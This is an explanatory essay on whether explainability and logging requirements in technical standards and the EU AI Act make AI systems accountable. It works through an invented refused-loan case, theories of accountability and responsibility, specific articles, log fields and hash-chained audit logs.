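# Whether Explainability Requirements in Technical Standards Make AI Systems Accountable

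## What explanation, traceability and accountability mean

Explainability requirements are provisions in technical standards and laws that oblige the makers or users of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to be able to give understandable reasons for its outputs. They usually come with a duty to keep logs, which are automatic records of events while the system runs. Governments and standards bodies give several reasons for these measures. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) observe in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that one recurring reason is to let people find out what went wrong, and who should answer for it, when an automated system causes harm.

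An invented case shows why that is harder than it sounds. An applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank uses a vendor's model to score applications from 0 to 1 and lends only at 0.50 or above. This applicant scores 0.10, so a loan officer signs the refusal, and the bank gives the reason as "debts too high". The reason correctly describes what the model did, since the debts in the file lowered the score. But the file was wrong because a credit bureau, a firm that collects people's borrowing records and supplies them to lenders, had listed as open a debt that the applicant had already paid.

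The bureau, the vendor, the bank and the officer all contributed to this refusal. The explanation "Debts too high" doesn't identify any of them, or show where the debt figure came from, who chose the 0.50 cut-off or whether the officer could have overruled the model. With a cut-off of 0.05, the same applicant would have received the loan despite the same faulty file.

An explanation is an account, given to a particular audience, of why an AI system produced an output. Explainability is the property of a system that lets that audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the choices, and the people or organisations, that led to it. The applicant has an explanation but no way to trace the outcome.

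### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is a looser word than either. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional tribunal or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the judgement can have consequences for the actor. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union (EU), but the definition could also apply to a bank.

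Suppose that a financial supervisor looks into the refused loan. The bank must first supply information: the score, the file, its reasons for relying on both, and the policy behind the cut-off. The supervisor then asks questions, such as why nobody compared the bureau's record with the applicant's own papers. Next, the supervisor reaches a judgement, perhaps that the bank's checks were too weak. Consequences may follow, such as a fine or an order to reconsider the application. Bovens counts informing, debating and judging as the stages, and treats consequences as a possible result of judgement. For him, consequences must be possible, even if the forum imposes none, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish.

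"Debts too high" is at most a small part of the first of these stages. Bovens uses "explanation" to mean an actor's account of its own conduct. The bank chose a vendor, set a threshold, trusted a data source and let an officer sign, and the reason it gave covers none of this. The applicant can ask questions, but she is a weak forum on her own, because the bank can ignore her unless she can take the matter to a body with power over it. Bovens holds that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, so the bank could publish the whole model without having to answer to anyone.

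Boch, Hohma and Trauth (2022), in *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI*, define the term differently. They start from a dictionary definition and split accountability into responsibility and explanation. By that definition, a system that explains itself already provides half of what accountability needs, which may be why explainability looks so promising to people who write requirements. They also bring in Bovens's relation later, when they discuss ethics. His definition is more useful for judging whether a requirement works, because an outsider can check whether some forum was able to question the bank and act on the answers. Williams and colleagues make this check more detailed with six questions that the bank's reason leaves unanswered: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and through what mechanism.

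Even a forum with full powers may struggle to find the right actor. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people handle a policy, some move on, and the organisation's conduct results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four strategies, in which the forum holds to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Courts often choose the organisation because they then do not have to search for individuals. Bovens thinks holding each individual to account is the most morally defensible strategy, but it also needs the most detailed records. All four strategies assume a single organisation. The loan involves three, so the supervisor has to work out which to approach before it can choose a strategy.

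### Causing, blame, liability and repair

Asking who is responsible for the refusal can mean several things. All four parties helped cause it, but that alone does not settle who is to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, illustrates this with a laboratory scientist who drops a tube of toxin because a fly gets in her eye, and the same scientist dropping it on purpose to kill her colleagues. She causes the deaths in both cases but deserves condemnation only in the second. The chapter also describes the duties that come with a role. If the loan officer's job includes checking files, the officer may deserve blame for signing without looking. If the bank left no time for checking, more of the blame belongs with whoever designed the job.

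Legal liability is a separate matter and depends on the jurisdiction. Under strict liability, a court can order a party to pay compensation even if it took every reasonable care. The duty to put things right is also separate, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. The bureau has to correct the entry and the bank has to run the application again, regardless of fault. The applicant may care most about this duty.

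An explanation of the model's output bears on cause, and on only one link of it, the step from the file to the score.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that no one can be responsible for what certain machines do. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the familiar condition that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. For an ordinary machine, this condition makes it clear who is responsible. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for what happens if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

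A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a learning procedure that worked, and could not have predicted the settings the system would learn. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He does not expect society to give up such machines, and he doubts that human supervision can always close the gap. For example, if a program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, there is no pathologist to check its diagnoses.

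The refused loan fits this account badly. It was refused because the bureau made a false entry and the bank chose a number, not because of anything the model had taught itself. The case is much closer to the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses to distinguish the problem of many hands from a true gap. Nearly 200 people died, and the causes included doors that a crewman had left open, a check that nobody made and flaws in the ship's design. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to know who was responsible for what. Better records help with that problem, but they cannot make someone responsible when nobody is.

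Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to this argument into those that doubt responsibility gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern and those that accept them and worry. Kiener (2024) denies the gaps most directly in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI brings an abundance of responsibility. His case rests on what he calls strict moral answerability. Even without being at fault, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener's example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but the parents may demand that he account for his part, and he owes them an answer.

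Engineers, testers, managers and users of an AI system all have obligations to guard against the harms it might do, so when it does harm, many of them meet both conditions. In the loan example, the bureau, the vendor, the bank and the officer plausibly all meet them. Kiener presents this as a dilemma, because it is impractical to call everyone to account and arbitrary to pick out a few.

This closes Matthias's gap only for someone who accepts responsibility without control. A critic can object that answerability is a weak substitute and still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener replies that once people have a fair practice of answering to one another, the critic must show why anyone needs blame as well. The handbook chapter's challenge to the control condition is more cautious. If a driver with epilepsy knows the risk, sets out anyway, and crashes during a seizure, she is responsible even though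 she could not control the wheel at the time. But a gap may remain, according to the chapter, where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Kiener's weaker notion is enough to begin with for accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum needs an actor who must answer, but it can wait to assign blame until it has heard the answer. Kiener also insists that answerability is different from explainability. The lorry driver may fulfil his duty in a sentence or two, without a detailed report of how the accident happened.

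### Kinds of explanation and record

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) gives linear regression as the typical example, provided that it is not needlessly complex, because a person can work through the calculation and say what each part does. A bank's points table, which adds points for income and deducts them for each open debt, would qualify. A post hoc explanation comes after the output, from a separate method or the model's own commentary, rather than directly from the computation. One common technique repeatedly makes slight changes to the inputs and observes which ones move the score. Another looks for a counterfactual, such as how far the debts would have to fall for the score to reach 0.50.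 Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, and critics doubt that post hoc explanations are reliably faithful. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not have helped this applicant, though, because a points table deducts points for any debt that the file lists as open, whether or not it has been paid.

Logs record events but not the reasons for them. A log entry for the loan might hold the time, the model version, the inputs, the score of 0.10, the cut-off in force and the name of the officer who signed. An investigator could see from it that the model's inputs listed the debt as open, but not whether it really was. Checking that requires an audit trail, meaning logs and documents that together let an outsider reconstruct what happened and who did what. Here the trail would include the bureau's data delivery, the applicant's proof of payment,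 the vendor's test reports and the minutes of the meeting where the bank set the cut-off at 0.50. Williams and colleagues quote a definition of traceability from the European Commission's expert group on AI, which covers a system's data, development and deployment processes. A trail could be complete by that definition and still omit the name of the person who approved the cut-off.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

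Most duties to explain and to keep records reach engineers through technical standards, which are voluntary by default. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish several grades of document. A technical specification covers a subject that is still developing, or on which the committee cannot yet reach the agreement that a full standard needs. An international standard has passed a formal vote of national standards bodies. Neither is law, but a contract can bind a vendor to either one, and a regulator may treat it as evidence of good practice.

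EU law gives harmonised standards more weight than other standards. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write these standards, which put the Act's legal requirements into technical terms. A joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI since June 2021. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including logging, transparency towards users and human oversight. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

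That citation gives a system built to the standard a presumption of conformity, which means the system is treated as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. The standard stays voluntary, but a vendor that complies by another route must show that its system meets the requirements without the help of the presumption. As of May 2026, the Commission expected the first harmonised standards for the Act later that year, followed by its own review.

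International standards can become part of this system because an agreement between CEN and ISO lets Europe adopt an ISO text in full, but adoption is not automatic. The Commission gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. Its aims and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard, and a 42001 certificate gives a vendor no presumption of conformity. Even when a vendor earns the presumption, it covers only the vendor's own system, not the bureau's false entry or the bank's choice of 0.50.

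## What current standards and the EU AI Act require

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider, such as the vendor in the loan example, develops an AI system or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as the bank, uses a system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, the category with the most demanding rules short of a ban, so those rules cover both firms. The credit bureau has no role under the Act if it only supplies records.

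The EU AI Act and its related standards cover explanations, logs and responsibilities in largely separate provisions. The provisions on explanation and logging mostly describe what to produce and contain little about who is accountable for the result. The Act assigns that accountability mainly through the roles of provider and deployer and through its rules on quality management.

### Standards and guidance on explanation

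The most detailed document on explanation is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification published in September 2025. It defines explainability as above, relative to a given audience, so a scoring model could be explainable to the vendor's engineers but not to the applicant.

The specification lists a dozen kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors, regulators, data providers (such as the bureau) and "AI subjects" (such as the applicant). Their objectives differ. A developer may want to find bugs, a user may want to know how far to rely on the system, and a service provider may want to show that it complies with the law. The specification also covers a broad range of methods, including empirical analysis of a model's behaviour, post hoc methods for single outputs and for whole models,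 inherently interpretable components, and systems that generate a rationale as an extra output. It describes these methods and guides the choice among them, so a vendor could follow it closely without owing the applicant an explanation.

A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft allows an explanation to express either a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, or a justification, which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision. Suppose the model had marked the applicant down because of her postcode, although her debts alone would also have justified a refusal. "Debts too high" would be a justification, and so an explanation by the draft's definition, even though her debts had not caused the low score. The draft also lists finding the causes of an incorrect decision as a goal of explainability, but a justification may not identify them.

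An annex covers concerns and limitations, which in the draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. ISO classes the annex as informative, so it adds no requirements.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 (none) to 5, rather than cataloguing methods. It has a separate scale for each of five audiences: users, the general public, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and expert witnesses or advisers in legal proceedings. Developers can use the scales to specify a new system, and assessors can use them to grade an existing one.

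Because the scales are separate, a system can score well for users and badly for investigators. A loan officer may be satisfied with a short reason on the screen, but an investigator who arrives months later depends on what the system recorded at the time, and an expert witness has to explain that record to a court. Investigators and expert witnesses both work for bodies that can judge an actor's conduct, so including them brings IEEE 7001 closer than TS 6254 to accountability in Bovens's sense. However, a high grade describes only the system and does not require anyone to appear before a court.

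The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) proposes that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, which should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for. The report distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, as the refused loan example illustrates.

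NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) treats accountability separately from explainability and recommends organisational practices to support it. These include documenting roles and lines of communication, and having executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. A bank that adopted these practices would know more about who approved the 0.50 cut-off than it could learn from any explanation of the model. The framework itself imposes no penalty on a bank that ignores it.

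In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) reviewed EU, US and UK policies and standards and found that these often rely on coarse notions of explanation. They suggest that policymakers mainly saw explanations as a tool for managing risk, and that there was no consensus on what makes an algorithmic explanation valid or whether organisations could feasibly provide one. They recommend making clear who is accountable for providing explanations. Their review predates both TS 6254 and the final AI Act. TS 6254 addresses part of the criticism with a detailed vocabulary, but it does not specify who is accountable for providing explanations.

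### What the AI Act requires firms to explain

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that identify the provider and describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, required human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, which is a weaker requirement than a duty to build in such an ability. The vendor owes all of this to the bank, and the applicant has no claim to it under Article 13.

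Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The vendor must therefore make it possible for the loan officer to override the output, and the bank has to give the officer the authority to do so.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right of her own. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements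 of the decision.

Article 86 requires more than a list of influential inputs, because the bank would have to explain what part the model played alongside the officer. The bank might have to disclose that a score below 0.50 normally leads to refusal. It is less clear whether the source of the debt figure, which is the fact the applicant most needs, counts as a "main element". Article 86 does not require the bank to correct the file or reconsider the application. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and data protection law has overlapping rules.

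### What the logs have to contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of automatically recording events over their lifetime. These records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. For most systems, the Act specifies only these purposes and leaves the choice of log fields to providers and standards.

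Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law, so the bank's logs may last longer than the vendor's. If the applicant discovers the bureau's mistake eight months after the refusal, the vendor may lawfully have deleted its copy. National authorities can demand access to a provider's logs, but these articles don't give the applicant that right.

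The Act's only detailed list of log contents is for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Under Article 12(3), those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item relates to Article 14(5), which generally forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 12 does not require other high-risk systems to record who checked their output, so a credit-scoring log can comply with it without naming the loan officer.

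Two unfinished standards are meant to fill in the detail. One is international, ISO/IEC 24970. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the draft that went to a vote in November 2025. The draft lists auditing, compliance and "broader accountability" among the purposes of logs. It recommends that clear objectives guide logging, and gives user redress as one example. A log entry can include a timestamp, an event-type code, the data itself, and an identifier for the component or person that generated it. Events may include a user overriding the system.

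The draft's requirements are narrower than its aims. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Logging functions "shall" let a reader trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Timestamps are only recommended. Risk also determines which events the system detects and which it logs. The draft requires technical documentation that, as applicable, explains and justifies these choices and specifies any interaction with human controllers, who are people authorised to take control of the system.

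For the refused loan, what gets logged would depend largely on what the vendor considers a risk. A vendor worried about cyberattacks and drifting accuracy might log both thoroughly and pay little attention to how officers approve refusals. An auditor could at least ask for the written justification and dispute it. According to the draft's introduction, developers also cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down.

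The European companion is EN 18229-1. Its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and to separate standards on risk and quality management, and it links its general requirements to levels of traceability. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft sets requirements for identifying relevant events through risk management, for monitoring by the provider and deployer, and for the instructions for use. It also has special provisions for remote biometric identification. Its table of contents has only one heading about people involved in review, and that heading falls within those special provisions, in line with the Act.

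Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, writes that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European one, EN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. In June 2026 he reported that the first had reached its final draft and the second was out for public comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 designation, but the European catalogue lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Vendors cannot yet rely on either standard for a presumption of conformity.

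### Where the rules assign responsibility

The provider must ensure that a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on logging, transparency and oversight. In the Act as adopted in 2024, breaches of a provider's or deployer's main duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small firms. That ceiling does not apply to Article 86, although member states can set penalties for other breaches. A bank's existing financial supervisor generally enforces the Act, so the supervisor imagined earlier as the bank's forum would have enforcement powers.

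Article 17 comes closest to assigning responsibility inside an organisation. It requires the provider to run a quality management system with written policies on matters such as design, testing, data, incident reporting and record-keeping. The system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of these matters. An investigator could use the framework to find out who at the vendor was supposed to test the model or report a serious incident, but it does not show who made a particular decision. The Act has no matching article for deployers, so the person at the bank who chose the cut-off need not appear in any such framework.

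*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, makes implementation of the quality system proportionate to the provider's size. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms set one up in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. Providers must still apply the rigour needed to make their AI systems compliant.

EN 18286:2026 is a standard for the quality management requirements in Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act and says that it covers how organisations that provide AI systems define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. A vendor that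 follows the standard can now have a presumption of conformity for the Article 17 requirements it covers, but not for the logging or explanation duties.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the bank could adopt it as well as the vendor. It follows ISO's common template for management system standards, which requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities for relevant roles. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026) records its adoption as a European standard, but this is different from citation under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared 42001 with Article 17 and found nothing in it on a regulatory compliance strategy, on reporting serious incidents or on communicating with authorities. Those duties connect a firm to outside forums. A 42001 certificate may usefully show that a firm has allocated jobs internally,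 but it does not make the firm answerable to anyone with power over it.

Article 26 sets separate duties for deployers such as the bank. The bank must use the system according to the instructions, monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The bureau's entry could meet that requirement, because a record of debts is relevant to a loan even when it is wrong. Data protection law deals with accuracy more directly.

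Article 27 also requires banks that use AI for credit scoring to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover how human oversight will work and what the bank will do if risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a plan for who at the bank answers to a refused applicant. The assessment covers the system's general use, so it would not identify who handled her file.

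Under Article 25, a bank becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the vendor's model or substantially modifies it. Choosing a cut-off within a range the vendor planned for would probably not count as a substantial modification. After the 2026 amendment, a vendor that loses the provider role this way must normally give the new provider documentation, technical access, and information about known limitations and failure modes. The amended article also requires a written agreement between a provider and any third party whose models, tools or services it builds into a high-risk system. That rule would not cover a bureau that sells data directly to the bank, so the Act applies least to the party that made the false entry.

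### When the duties apply

Almost none of these duties bind the vendor or the bank yet. The rules for Annex III systems, including credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the amending regulation was adopted on 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal dates it 8 July. The Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

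Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, due by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. According to the European Parliament briefing, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed in November for more openness about how these bodies work.

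The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation's recital on the new dates postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

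Older systems may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. This exemption could cover the vendor's scoring model until it is significantly redesigned. For AI in regulated products, the Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection. In those cases, it may limit duties under the Act, including logging and the accountability framework.

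### The instruments compared

In the table, "responsible party" means someone the instrument makes answerable for a duty, and "consequence" means what follows from the instrument itself, excluding contracts and other laws. The AI Act fines are those in the 2024 text.

| Instrument | What it calls for | From whom | For whom | Responsible party | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Nothing fixed; guidance on choosing explanation methods | Any organisation that uses it | A dozen kinds of stakeholder | None | None |
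| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency at a graded level | Developers and assessors | Users, public, certifiers, investigators, expert witnesses | Grades systems, not people | None |
| NIST guidance | Accurate, understandable explanations; documented roles | Organisations that volunteer | Intended audience; the organisation itself | Executives, as a recommended practice | None |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft) | Risk-based logs and reasons for what they include | Organisations that build or run the system | Log users, including auditors | The organisation, for security and privacy of logs | None |
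| EN 18229-1 (draft) | Logging capabilities and documentation | Mainly providers | Providers and deployers | Provider, through the Act | Presumption of conformity, once final and cited |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Provider | Provider, deployer, authorities | Provider; names of verifiers only for remote biometric identification | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretable output and instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Provider | Fines |
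| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Provider | People who oversee it | Provider | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 17 | Quality system with an accountability framework | Provider | Provider's staff, authorities | Management and staff, by role | Fines |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Oversight, monitoring, retained logs, notice to people affected | Deployer | Authorities, provider, decision subjects | Deployer | Fines |
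| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Deployer | Decision subject | Deployer | No fine at EU level; national penalties possible |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system for Article 17 | Provider | Provider, authorities | Provider | Presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | AI management system with assigned roles | Any provider or user of AI | The organisation, certifiers | Top management, which assigns the roles | No presumption of conformity |

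## The case that explanations and records make someone answerable

The best case for requiring explanations and logs is that they work together. An explanation exposes a fault in a decision, records show which choice led to the fault, and a forum such as a court or regulator can act against whoever is responsible for that choice. The idea is older than today's AI systems. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) credits Weitzner and colleagues with an early version in computer science. They proposed making data leaks easy for investigators to trace, so that existing law could punish whoever caused them, rather than relying only on barriers to prevent leaks.

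### From a reason to a fault

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) sets out the legal argument. It argues that an explanation should let an observer see how far a particular input determined or influenced the output, and should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently.

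"Debts too high" identifies only a main factor in the decision. Knowing what would have changed the decision helps the applicant more. Suppose the bank deletes the paid debt from her file, runs the model again and gets a score of 0.70 instead of 0.10. That would show that she was refused the loan because of the bureau's entry. Nobody has to look inside the model for this test, so the vendor can allow it without revealing trade secrets.

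Doshi-Velez and colleagues also asked when a decision-maker owes an explanation, and found three conditions. The decision must affect someone else, knowing whether it was wrong must be of some use, and there must be grounds for suspecting an error. Similarly, a claimant in a US civil court must show an injury that the court can redress and present evidence of a mistake, and the defendant must then offer an innocent explanation or concede the error. The applicant meets all three conditions, because the refusal harmed her, the bank can run the application again, and her proof of payment contradicts the file. The group recommended that AI systems provide explanations wherever the law would require a human to, so that decision-makers cannot "hide" behind them.

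In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues against philosophers who think a sufficiently accurate system does not need explanation. After a mistake, he argues, people have to find out why it happened and who must fix it. If an officer says she relied on an opaque model, and nobody knows why the model erred, the inquiry stalls. He admits that people can sometimes guess the cause from the output, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and that current explanation methods mostly fall short. He would therefore require an explanation of the final decision, which a person can give if the AI system only supports her own reasoning.

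In a related argument about human control, Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, says that explanations let people justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action helps make them responsible for it, and that responsibility is part of what makes their control over the system meaningful. On this view, a loan officer who does not know what lowered an applicant's score cannot properly justify the decision she signed.

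All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad reason. Robbins disputes that in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), arguing that requiring explicable AI presupposes a list of acceptable considerations for each decision, and that such a list would preclude the use of machine learning. A partial list may be enough, however. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that society often prescribes factors that must or must not count, and an explanation can reveal that a forbidden factor was used. The refused loan shows a different weakness. Debt is a proper reason to refuse a loan, so the explanation "debts too high" reveals the error only to someone who already knows that the applicant has paid.

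### From a fault to the choice behind it

In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it, and for what purpose. Records must connect the system's construction and operation to the human decisions behind them. Kroll derived software requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps between the two.

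For the loan, a record of operation would show that the score of 0.10 fell below the cutoff of 0.50. Kroll's definition also covers why the bank chose that cutoff. The bank may have wanted to limit losses or to keep approvals within what its staff could handle, and these are different choices to defend before a supervisor.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) ties traceability to a given time, which matters because the bank may have changed both its model and its cut-off since the refusal. The trail also has to cross company boundaries, because model inspection alone would stop at the vendor's software. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance", which follows data into and out of decisions across organisations. The paper also notes that this research sets out what should be traceable but does not map where the trail breaks down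 in a large deployed recommender system.

Someone has to plan these records before any dispute arises. A doctor can usually give the reasons for a diagnosis months later, but as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, an AI system does not automatically store information about its decisions. They recommend keeping the data from each decision so that an investigator can reconstruct and probe the decision. When evidence is missing, courts can already draw inferences against the party that could have supplied it, or impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping.

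The AI Act largely leaves open which fields a credit-scoring log should contain. But to identify everyone who contributed to the refusal, the records would need at least the following fields, shown here with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the refused loan | Whom it leads to | What its absence hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed in March | Vendor | Whether an update made debts count more heavily |
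| Input and its source | One open debt, from the bureau's May delivery | Bureau | Whether the error came from the bureau, the applicant or the bank's own typing |
| Score and threshold in force | 0.10 against 0.50 | Bank | How much of the outcome came from the bank's policy |
| Who approved the threshold, when and why | Head of credit risk, in February, with minutes | Whoever set the cut-off | That a person chose the number at all |
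| Who reviewed the case, what they saw and what they did | Loan officer saw the score but not the proof of payment, and signed after 40 seconds | Officer, or whoever designed the job | Whether anyone checked the file, or had the chance to |

A missing field can misdirect an inquiry as well as slow it down. If the log omits the approver of the threshold, the officer may be the only person listed. If it omits the model version and the vendor has since moved to version 4.3, rerunning the corrected file tests a different model from the one used to refuse the loan.

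The scoring software cannot supply some of these fields. The threshold was approved in a meeting, so the bank has to link the minutes to the log by hand or through its change-management system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for audit trails that could run from an institution's work on defining the problem through to the analysis of accidents, but judged that they were not yet a mature mechanism for AI.

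### Making the record hard to rewrite

A supervisor also needs to know that nobody edited the log after the complaint arrived. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share one. The system computes a hash for each log entry e_i as follows:

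`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

The two bars mean that the system joins the previous hash to the new entry before applying H. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Each hash therefore depends on the current entry and on every entry before it.

Suppose the bank's log has four entries: the approval of the threshold (e_1), the bureau's delivery (e_2), the score (e_3) and the officer's signature (e_4). The bank sends h_4 to its supervisor the same day. Later, a manager edits e_1 to make it look as though a colleague approved the threshold. That changes h_1, which changes h_2, and so on through h_4. When the supervisor recomputes the chain from the bank's file, the result doesn't match the h_4 the bank sent, so the supervisor knows someone has altered the file.

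The protection depends on that outside copy. If the bank keeps the only copy of the chain, the manager can edit e_1, recompute all the later hashes and leave a log that looks consistent. A dishonest bank could also keep two chains and show a different one to each inspector. If the bank deletes the newest entries, the shorter chain is still valid, and an outsider can detect the deletion only by holding a hash from one of the deleted entries.

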